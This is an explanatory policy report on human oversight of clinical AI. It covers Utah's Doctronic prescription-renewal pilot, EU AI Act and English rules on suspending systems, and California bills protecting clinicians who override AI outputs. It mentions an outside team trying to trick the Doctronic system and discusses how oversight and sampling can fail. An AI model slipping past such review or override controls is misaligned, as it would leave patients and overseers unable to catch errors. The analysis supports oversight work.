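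The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the two state agencies. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But the company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Boyd, the office's director, later prepared slides for the medical board that list updated liability terms among the changes made.

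Each renewal needs a named prescriber, and the Division will not discipline a clinician solely for being that prescriber, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. This protection might not cover a physician who reads a case and wrongly approves it, because that physician has done more than serve as the named prescriber. If it does not, a physician who checks cases carefully runs a greater risk of discipline than one who never reads them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an error injures a patient.

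### What the results show

Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that its AI matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. The figure came from a study of urgent-care visits, not renewals, and both of the company's founders were among the study's authors. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases.

The state published results from the first five months of the trial in May 2026, but these also come from Doctronic's own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software had recommended it. Physicians thought 69% of the software's referrals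 were necessary.

For every 100 requests, the software recommended about 72 renewals, and the first physician accepted about 66 of them. About two remained unaccepted after a second physician's review. The first physician's 91% acceptance rate is the better guide to performance, because the second physician saw only cases the first had doubts about and so could raise the figure but never lower it. Both physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not see a problem it had failed to ask about. They may also have been swayed by its recommendation, as the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were.

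The sample is also small. If physicians checked 250 unrelated renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% (3 divided by 250, a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence when a study finds no events). At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors.

There is little independent evidence about the system. An outside team tried to trick it and found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the trial's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state has begun an independent review of the physicians' findings, but all the accuracy figures published so far come from the company.

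Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, because physicians thought many of its referrals were unnecessary. In its data sheet, the state welcomed caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. The state is right to wait, because a system tuned to refer fewer patients would differ somewhat from the one physicians checked. Mello warns more generally that vendors may change a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

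### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

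The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that the company would have to show consistent safety before the next phase. It also stated that the board's role was advisory. Boyd's office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

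The state defends Phase One in its reply, but the more serious objection concerns the later phases. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the current reviews but opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. Promising physician review does not resolve this objection, because the purpose of the trial is to reduce that review.

A better defence is that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. The state's memorandum notes that busy clinics approve many from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. Oskowitz calls the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which no published result supports. The company also argues that delays do harm, and its other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to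 patients not taking their medicines. But Pavelle himself puts the share due to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost, at about 30%, so most of those patients had problems other than an expired prescription.

The memorandum acknowledges that a dispensing record is a poor substitute for a patient's full medical record, and that the missing information matters most in long-term care, which Doctronic handles. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and recording the reason if they decline. It discusses requiring one of these but rejects the idea because the drug list already excluded the drugs for which records mattered most.

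That reasoning is weak. The memorandum says the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, which physicians normally monitor with blood tests. For apixaban, the memorandum proposes requiring blood test results and having the software ask every patient about signs of bleeding, such as bruising or blood in the urine, and refer anyone who reports them to a physician. It also proposes removing flecainide from the list. Boyd's slides report that one drug was removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says the state dropped two.

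### Approval before the renewal or review afterwards

Suppose the man mentions dark stools, a possible sign of bleeding, but the software misses this warning and renews his apixaban. In Phase One, a physician can read his answers and stop the prescription. In Phase Two, he may have taken the drug for several days before a physician reads his answers, although the physician can still phone him. In Phase Three, there is at least a 90% chance that nobody will review his case.

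Sampling can show whether the system works well in general, but it does little to protect an individual patient. If 1 renewal in 200 is unsafe and the software issues 1,000 a month, five patients a month get an unsafe renewal. A 10% sample covers 100 cases and has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing none of the five. Over six months the reviewers would very probably find at least one, but by then about 30 patients would have received an unsafe renewal, on average 27 of them outside the sample.

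Prior approval has a drawback too. If the physician takes three days to answer, the man may run out of apixaban and risk another clot, like the patients in the warfarin trial whose treatment lapsed. Review afterwards makes sense for a drug that is unlikely to do harm before someone checks, such as a nasal spray for allergies. For apixaban, prompt approval beforehand is safer, perhaps with a few days' supply if no physician answers in time.

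Utah's newer trials cover both new prescriptions and renewals. Nolla Health's trial, which began in October 2026, lets AI write new prescriptions, but only for eight topical acne treatments. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 patients weekly afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The medical board chose a physician to oversee the reviews, which addresses part of its complaint about Doctronic. August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults, and licensed prescribers will initially check each refill before it is issued, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight.

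### Sorting actions by risk

An alternative to moving every drug through the same phases is to decide how much approval each action needs. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, describe AI agents for kidney care that monitor a patient over time and may carry out some actions, propose others and escalate cases to clinicians, all within limits the institution sets. The paper is a conceptual roadmap, not a test of such a system, but the distinction is useful for renewals:

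| Tier | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Renewing an allergy spray when nothing has changed | Software, within written limits |
| Confirmed | Renewing apixaban when every answer is reassuring | Software proposes, and a physician approves before it goes out |
| Escalated | Any sign of bleeding on apixaban | A physician takes over the case |

Doctronic's system already escalates some cases, but its review phases depend on the number of patients, not on the drug. The first 250 patients might include 100 on blood pressure tablets and only three on apixaban, yet under the agreement both drugs would move from prior approval to review after renewal at the same time. Counting 250 renewals in each drug class, as Politico described, would partly fix this. A tiered system could keep apixaban under prior approval permanently.

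Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that autonomous diagnostic systems must, at a minimum, have human override built in, so that there is always a way to take an output to a person. They call a system autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input, produces an output meant for action, and requires no human review before that action. Their cases come from sub-Saharan Africa. They report that patients screened for tuberculosis by software in Tanzania have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. A patient with the disease could be sent home untreated.

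If their definition were extended to prescribing, it would cover Doctronic in Phases Two and Three but not in Phase One. Utah mostly meets their condition, since patients can ask for a physician and pharmacists can refer any renewal. The weak point is the identity and label check. If the software cannot read the man's worn label, it gives him an email address for technical support, and he may run out of apixaban before he realises he could have asked for a physician.

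## Suspending a whole system under EU and English rules

Utah's AI office can end the Doctronic trial at any time, which would stop every patient's renewals at once. A hospital faces a similar decision when software goes wrong for a whole ward, but the first to notice is usually a nurse or junior physician whose authority covers one patient at a time.

In the European Union (EU), the rules for suspending a whole system come from the AI Act, which regulates AI products and the organisations that use them. England, which is outside the EU, relies on DCB0160, a National Health Service (NHS) standard for managing the risks of health software, whether or not it uses AI.

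### What the manufacturer must build

The Act divides its duties between the provider, normally the manufacturer, and the deployer, here the hospital. *Article 14*, the rule on human oversight as published online by the European Commission, requires the provider to design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build controls into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

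Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to software that recommends heparin rates.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know that the software has no field for a stomach ulcer |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Check the rate against the blood test before agreeing |
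| Interpret the output correctly | See which weight and test result the rate is based on |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Reject the new rate and keep the old one |
| Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state | Turn off recommendations while the pumps keep running at the rates physicians have approved |

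Article 14 covers both overriding a single output and stopping the whole system, but it leaves important details to the manufacturer. It doesn't define a safe state, which for a closed-loop pump would be something like its fallback mode, and it doesn't require a separate switch for each ward. If the software has a single switch for the whole hospital and the system is faulty on one ward, staff must either leave it running there or also stop it on the wards where it works.

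Article 14 therefore gives staff the means to control a system, but not permission to use them. The controls are for the people the hospital has assigned to oversee the system, who may not include a bedside nurse. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. It sets no minimum number of people for a decision about treatment.

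### What the hospital must do

This permission comes from the Act's requirements for hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A nurse who can recognise a dangerous rate but has to ask before rejecting it lacks the authority, and a medical director who has never used the software lacks the competence. The Act doesn't define support, but it would be hard to argue that a nurse with nobody to call at night had enough of it.

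The same article names no profession and leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, so it could assign oversight to nurses, physicians or a central monitoring team. Even a rule like the one Melissa Beebe described at UC Davis, where a nurse needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert, might comply if the physician were the assigned overseer and could answer in time. The article also does not prohibit disciplining an overseer who stops a system that turns out to be working properly.

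The hospital must monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions. If it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed "may" present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authority that supervises the product. The Act uses the definition of "risk" in general product law, which is roughly a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One poor heparin recommendation would usually be a reason to override. If the software gave similar recommendations to several patients, the hospital would have to consider suspending it. It would not need proof of a defect, because reason to consider that there may be a risk is enough.

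The wording covers some faults more clearly than others. Suppose the software works as designed but the hospital's own records system sends it the wrong patient weights. Because the danger comes from the hospital's data, the manufacturer could argue that the product was not being used as instructed. The hospital would still be in breach of its separate duty to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. In practice, the hospital should stop the software whichever kind of fault it is and work out the cause afterwards.

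After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately inform the manufacturer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the manufacturer, it takes on the manufacturer's reporting duties. But Article 26 does not specify who inside the hospital decides to suspend the system, how quickly that person must act, or who may turn it back on. Who may turn it back on matters because a manufacturer can give an assurance that it has fixed a fault without anyone checking the system on the ward where the fault appeared.

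Hospitals that breach the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). The Act sets no fine for suspending a system unnecessarily, although patients may be worse off without it. Hospitals must also tell staff and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. That would be a sensible time to tell them who can stop it, but the Act does not require this.

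### Logs and the six-month minimum

Anyone reviewing a suspension will need to know what the system did beforehand. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major modifications, and events that help the manufacturer and the hospital monitor the system.

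The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the manufacturer's duty, and Article 26 sets out the hospital's. If the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may control very little of the log. It would need a contract that lets it get the rest quickly, since it may have to explain a patient's treatment without waiting for the manufacturer.

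Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require a clinical system's log to show who overrode an output or why. It requires a log to name the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A hospital's log could therefore meet the Act's minimum without showing which nurse or physician rejected a recommendation. The hospital would have to add that information to the patient's record.

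### Which systems count, and when the duties start

As of October 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

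A clinical system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The more common is through EU medical device law, which ranks devices from Class I, the lowest risk, to Class III. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that AI devices are automatically high-risk if they need an outside assessment, as those in Class IIa and above do. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in at least Class IIa. A system can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

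| System | Likely status | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI sepsis model, Class IIa or above | High-risk as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| AI controller in a closed-loop insulin pump | High-risk as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |
| AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency | High-risk by purpose, and often a device too | December 2, 2027, on a cautious reading |
| Drug alert that applies fixed rules | Possibly not AI under the Act | Possibly never |
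| Appointment scheduling tool | Minimal risk, according to Dennstädt and colleagues | No high-risk duties |

Two of these rows are uncertain. Under the amended Act, a triage tool that is also a medical device goes through the device assessment procedure, but the Act doesn't state which starting date applies to a system in both categories. It is also unclear whether the Act covers drug alerts. It defines AI partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and a fixed rule about warfarin and an antibiotic involves very little inference. But the amendment's list of AI technologies includes expert and knowledge-based systems, so a hospital cannot assume that older decision support falls outside the Act.

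The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples and were open for comment until July 23. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft treats AI that infers a patient's health from signals such as an electrocardiogram or the way the patient walks as biometric categorisation, which is also on the Annex III list. If the final version keeps this reading, some heart-monitoring software could face the 2027 date.

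Medical devices stayed under the Act, whereas machinery moved to a separate regime that relies mainly on its own product law. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for devices where device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission could limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, and must specify any limits by August 2, 2027. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so the change does not affect the hospital's duties to assign overseers and to suspend a dangerous system. Article 14 is probably fairly safe from limits too. Shojaei and colleagues found no specific requirement for human oversight in device law, which would make it hard to argue that device law offers equivalent protection.

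The rules may change again. Before the amendment passed, Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reported that a December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a device before August 2, 2028, it can continue to sell the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers hospitals that use the device. A private hospital could therefore install a sepsis model first sold before that date in 2031 and have no duty under Article 26 to suspend it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but it is unclear whether that includes every publicly funded hospital. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to delay major redesigns, including ones that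 would make a system easier to stop.

The delay will help hospitals that have not prepared. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Their guide gives the deadline as August 2026, but the amendment has since postponed it.

### A prostate scan that no radiologist reads

Shojaei and colleagues examine how the rules would apply to a system that reads magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the prostate. They model the system on software from an international competition called PI-CAI and classify it as a Class III device. The study is a legal analysis with no patient data, so it cannot show whether such a system is safe.

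The software combines each man's scan with clinical information to check for cancer that is likely to matter to his health. If it rules this out with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. A radiologist reads all other scans, including likely negatives that fall short of that confidence. An earlier study found that filtering out straightforward negative scans could reduce radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

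The platform must let its users override the software and send any scan to a radiologist, for example because the image is blurred or the output doesn't match the scan. The paper does not restrict this power to one profession, but it divides up the checking. MRI operators flag poor images and departures from the scanning protocol, radiologists check samples of the scans they would otherwise never see, and urologists and pathologists report cases where later findings contradict the software. When the software confidently clears a man, the operator is often the only person who could notice a problem before the result goes out. The operator can judge the quality of the image but is not trained to diagnose cancer from it.

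When someone sends a cleared scan to a radiologist, for example because new test results have raised suspicion, the hospital should record the original output, the decision to escalate and the reason. Shojaei and colleagues suggest using short, structured fields in the radiology department's existing software. They also want the system's log to include its confidence scores, the model version, the scanner settings, the times, and users' actions and notes. This goes well beyond Article 12's minimum. If staff complete the fields, a reviewer could reconstruct what the software concluded and why a person disagreed.

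The six-month minimum for keeping logs looks too short here, because a missed prostate cancer may not be found until a scan a year or more later. The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a reviewer could still find out how the model worked in general, but perhaps not what it did with this man's scan. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which arguably obliges the hospital to keep these logs for years.

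Checking a sample of cleared scans has the same weakness as in Utah. If a hospital scans 2,000 men a year and the software clears one in eight, or 250, a 10% sample leaves 225 scans unread. Reports from urologists would probably reveal more of the missed cancers, but only after a delay.

If several cleared men turn out to have cancer, the hospital should treat the cases as a suspected serious incident. The Act requires a report within 10 days of a death and within 15 days for most other serious incidents, and device law has similar deadlines. Staff should preserve the scans and outputs. Shojaei and colleagues advise against local fixes during the investigation because changing a setting could hide the cause.

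The hospital can still protect patients in the meantime by suspending only part of the system. If the errors come from one scanner setting, it can turn off automatic clearance for scans made with that setting and send them all to a radiologist. In the example above, turning off automatic clearance entirely would give radiologists 250 more scans to read a year, or about five a week. That is manageable compared with taking 20 insulin pumps out of automatic mode in one night, so this hospital would have little excuse for waiting until it was certain.

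Reading every scan would also defeat the purpose of the software. Shojaei and colleagues argue that oversight should match the system's autonomy, with people reviewing uncertain cases and monitoring overall performance. They add that the Act is ambiguous about whether oversight means checking individual results or making sure the system works properly. The two interpretations give very different levels of protection to the men whom the software clears.

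### England's hazard log and clinical safety officer

DCB0160 applies to healthcare organisations in England that deploy health software, including electronic prescribing and AI. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 is the legal basis for both. They focus on how an organisation identifies and reduces risk, and contain much less than the AI Act about the controls a product must have.

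Under the 2018 edition of DCB0160, an organisation keeps a hazard log, a running list of the ways the software could harm patients. An entry for the heparin software might list a rate that is too high as the hazard, a wrong weight as the cause, and serious bleeding as the possible result. It would also rate the harm's severity and likelihood, and list the controls that reduce the risk, such as a physician's signature on each rate. If nurses later reported several wrong weights, the organisation would have to revisit the rating and perhaps add a control.

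The organisation also prepares a clinical safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the software is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A report summarises the case at important stages, such as before the software goes live. A safety case that is good for one hospital may be poor for another. For example, relying on a physician's signature makes sense where physicians review each rate, but not where they sign 40 at the end of a shift.

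A clinical safety officer oversees this work and approves the main documents. The officer must be an experienced clinician, such as a nurse, pharmacist or physician, with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management.

The officer's power is strongest before the software goes live, because the standard requires the officer's approval of the safety case report and the officer can withhold it. Once the software is running, the 2018 edition does not appear to give the officer an express power to switch it off. Senior management is responsible for resources and for accepting risk, and an officer who thinks a live system is unsafe would normally recommend suspension and escalate the concern to them. A hospital may delegate the power to suspend to the officer, but it would have to write that into its own rules.

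NHS England has been reviewing both standards. A revised edition may already have changed the officer's role, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on the 2018 arrangements.

### Who can switch it off at 2 a.m.?

Suppose a hospital laboratory changes its clotting test at midnight, and the heparin software starts reading every result as too low. By 2 a.m. it has recommended higher infusion rates for four patients on one ward. A nurse notices that one of the patients is bruising and that all four recommendations are increases.

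She can hold that patient's increase and call the physician, whichever country she works in. Suspending the software for the ward is harder because the people who could help have different powers. The table describes a typical hospital with no written rule for this situation.

| Person | Power over one patient's heparin | Power over the software |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Hold the increase and call the physician | Warn colleagues |
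| Physician on call | Order a different rate | Decline to use it for patients in the physician's care |
| Night site manager | None | Possibly authorise a suspension, but may not understand the fault |
| IT technician on call | None | Disable it, but usually only on someone's instruction |
| Clinical safety officer, in England | None, unless treating the patient | Recommend suspension, if anyone can reach the officer |
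| Manufacturer's support line | None | Possibly disable it remotely |

The technician can suspend the system but doesn't have permission to, the site manager may have permission but not know how, and neither has seen the patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight, which looks for faults across many cases and changes the system. At night a hospital has plenty of staff for real-time oversight but often nobody for systemic oversight. The paper warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

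Once its duties apply, the AI Act will give the nurse's hospital a strong reason to fill this gap, but it doesn't specify whom the nurse should call. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, and Article 26 requires that overseers have authority. The natural reading is that if the software runs at 2 a.m., someone with the authority to stop it must be on duty or on call. A hospital could reply that oversight only has to be proportionate, and that overriding each output until the morning is enough for software that only recommends a rate. This is plausible for one odd recommendation but much less so for four in two hours, and it would fail for a closed-loop pump, which acts without anyone's approval.

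In England, who can suspend a whole system depends on what the hospital decided before the software went live. If the hazard log includes a failure that affects many patients at once, the controls should include a way to suspend the software at any hour and name the role that can order it. The clinical safety officer can refuse to approve a safety case that lacks such a control, which is far more useful than being available by phone when the software fails at night. If the hospital has no such control, a nurse who needs to stop the software has to rely on its general emergency arrangements.

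A sensible rule in the EU or England would let the nurse in charge of the ward tell staff to stop following the software immediately. The nurse would need no technical access to do this. The site manager would then have the technician disable the software, and someone more senior would decide in the morning whether to suspend it elsewhere and when to restart it. The nurse would record the time, the reason and the patients affected. In the EU, the hospital would also have to inform the manufacturer and the authority without undue delay.

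Disabling the software would not correct the rates that staff had already raised. If nurses had accepted two of the four recommendations before anyone noticed the pattern, two pumps would continue to deliver too much heparin after the shutdown. The physician on call would need a list of every patient whose rate had changed since midnight and would have to review each one that night.

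## Californian and federal bills on the right to override

The EU and English rules focus on the product or the hospital, and what a bedside nurse may do depends on how the hospital applies them. American lawmakers have focused on the nurse or physician who disagrees with the software. Two Californian bills reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2026. He signed AB 1979, which protects clinicians' independent judgement in general terms, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected them from punishment for using that judgement. A federal bill, the Right to Override Act, would provide both protections.

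| Question | AB 1979 | AB 2575 | Right to Override Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became of it? | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 | Introduced in the Senate in October 2025 |
| May staff depart from an output? | Employers must take reasonable steps to preserve their judgement | Yes, as a matter of state policy | Yes, under a policy every employer must adopt |
| May an employer punish an override? | Not addressed | Not if the override is the only reason | Not if the override follows that policy |
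| May an employer punish reliance on an output? | Not addressed | Not if the reliance is the only reason | Not addressed |
| Who enforces it? | Mainly professional licensing boards | The state Labor Commissioner | Two federal departments, the states and the workers themselves |

### What AB 1979 requires

GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the signed text of the California law, which requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care. The requirement covers nurses and pharmacists as well as physicians, each within their scope of practice. The law counts only AI systems as clinical decision support. It would apply to a machine-learning sepsis alert but probably not to a drug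 alert that follows a fixed rule, because California, like the EU, defines AI partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output.

The law does not define a reasonable step. For the heparin software, a hospital might give physicians a way to decline the rate, a written policy that lets them do so, and enough time to check it. A physician expected to sign 40 rates in ten minutes could not judge each one independently. The law also does not mention overrides, reasons or records, so a hospital could comply without keeping any record of who disagreed with the software.

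The law does not settle whose judgement prevails when two licensed providers disagree, so its effect on the rule that Melissa Beebe described at UC Davis is unclear. Under that rule, a nurse needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert. Beebe could argue that drawing blood is part of her own care of the patient, so the hospital must leave that judgement to her. The hospital could reply that a physician, who is also a licensed provider, kept the power to decide, and that cancelling a test is outside a nurse's scope of practice.

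AB 1979 also prohibits hospitals from using AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and from letting AI perform such work independently. For example, a hospital could not use the heparin software to tell a healthcare assistant what rate to set on the pump, but could use it to remind her to weigh the patient. Students may still use AI tools in supervised training.

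The second ban would stop a clinic from copying the later phases of Utah's trial, in which software renews prescriptions before any physician has seen them. A company that sold renewals directly to patients might not count as a clinic or a physician's office, but California's ordinary rules against practising medicine without a licence would still apply to it.

A closed-loop insulin pump is a harder case because it adjusts the drip hundreds of times a day without a nurse, who would normally do that work. A hospital would argue that the pump does not act independently, because a physician ordered it and set the target, and a nurse supervises it. That seems the better reading, but the text could also be read to mean that the pump acts independently.

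Spokespeople for the bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, and its sponsor, the California Nurses Association, gave no examples of current AI uses that the bill bans, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report that relays a story from *The Mercury News*. The report also describes a July complaint to regulators, in which a healthcare workers' union said that an algorithm at Kaiser Permanente recommended levels of mental health care without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser did not comment on the complaint, but said that clinicians make its care decisions. If the union is right about how it works, the algorithm could become an early test of the new law.

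The exemptions cover routine administration. Hospitals may use automated systems for documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders or messages that a patient's record has changed. Booking and payment systems are outside the definition of clinical decision support if they do nothing that requires a licence.

The law's enforcement provisions are weak. A physician who breaks the law answers to one of the state's two medical boards. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction or a restraining order. Boards and enforcement agencies keep any other powers they have. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes violations generally as unprofessional conduct, which goes further than the law's wording. Boards mostly discipline individuals, but hospital management would normally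 be the one to require nurses to follow every alert. The law sets no fine for a hospital that adopts such a rule and gives the nurse no new right to sue.

### What the final text dropped

AB 1979 began as a minor wording change to a medical privacy law, according to official summaries collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). By March it had become a near-ban on clinical AI. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the March draft, and the California State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the April draft. By July the bill had the "reasonable steps" wording, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The table's last column is an interpretation of how each version would have affected the heparin software.

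| Draft | Main rule | Heparin software |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement | Probably banned, even if a physician checked every rate |
| April 23 | No clinical decision based solely on an output, and a professional must exercise independent judgement when approving one | Allowed, but a physician who signed without thinking would put the hospital in breach |
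| July 2 and final | Reasonable steps to preserve the ability to exercise judgement, and no AI performing licensed work independently | Allowed, as long as the physician can reject the rate |

The change from April to July matters most for automation bias. The April draft required professionals to use their judgement, while the final law requires only that they be able to. If a physician endangers her patients by accepting every rate without reading it, her hospital still complies with the final law as long as it gave her a fair chance to check. The April rule would have been hard to enforce, though, because a signature doesn't show whether the physician used her judgement. Hospitals would probably have added boxes for physicians to tick, which would have worsened alert fatigue.

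The possible penalties also shrank. According to several of the summaries that CalMatters collects, the new duties on facilities and clinics would expand the scope of a crime. The final summary mentions a crime only for a separate part of the law, which extends medical privacy rules to businesses that offer health chatbots.

These changes won over most of the opposition. *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a California Hospital Association alert (Farouk, 2026), urged the Assembly on May 19 to vote no unless the bill was amended, and argued that tools such as cancer detection and deterioration alerts save lives when clinicians stay in charge. The association later became neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026). The California Medical Association, which had objected that earlier versions would broadly ban AI tools, also became neutral. In early September, KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in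 healthcare* (2026) still listed hospital groups among the opponents, along with health plans and technology companies, who thought the bill defined AI too broadly. The station may have been describing earlier positions, or other hospital groups may still have objected.

### AB 2575 and retaliation

AB 1979 does not stop a hospital from disciplining a nurse for using the judgement the bill protects. Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575 addressed that problem. She introduced it after healthcare workers raised concerns about AI with her, according to Capitol Weekly, and the legislature passed it on August 31. The text sent to the governor, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from punishing or discriminating against staff who care directly for patients "based solely on" overriding an output or relying on one, as long as they were using professional judgement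 within their scope of practice.

Protecting reliance on the software as well as overrides was sensible. Suppose a nurse starts heparin at a rate that the software recommended and a physician approved, and the patient bleeds. If the law protected only overrides, her employer could blame her for trusting software it had told her to use. Nurses might then override good advice to protect their careers.

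Under the bill, workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies. That last duty could have defeated the protection, because a hospital could write a policy against overriding and then punish staff for breaking it. The bill therefore excluded any policy that required a worker to accept an output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it. If UC Davis had disciplined Beebe for declining the sepsis protocol without a physician's approval, it could not have relied on the approval rule alone, but it could still have argued that declining the test was outside her scope of practice.

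A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The Commissioner could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued a citation with a penalty, or sued the employer. The Commissioner's ruling would not have decided a malpractice case or licensing proceedings against the worker, so a nurse could have won her job back and still faced her licensing board over the same override.

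### Blaming the clinician who did not override

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits by patients. A person whose carelessness contributes to an injury is normally still liable if someone else's later carelessness also contributes. The exception is a superseding cause, a later event so independent and unexpected that courts no longer treat the first person's carelessness as a legal cause of the harm.

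Suppose the heparin software accepts a weight of 180 kilograms without a warning, although the clinic recorded 180 pounds last month, and recommends more than double the right rate. A physician signs the order, a nurse starts the drip, and the patient bleeds. He sues the manufacturer, which admits that the software should have flagged the weight but argues that any competent nurse or physician would have noticed such a high rate and overridden it. If the court treated their failure to override it as a superseding cause, the manufacturer would owe him nothing.

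AB 2575 would have banned this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, including the hospital. Defendants could still have argued that others shared the blame. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the manufacturer and 30% on the hospital for its staff's mistakes, the manufacturer's share of a $1 million award would be $700,000. The ban would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed caregivers.

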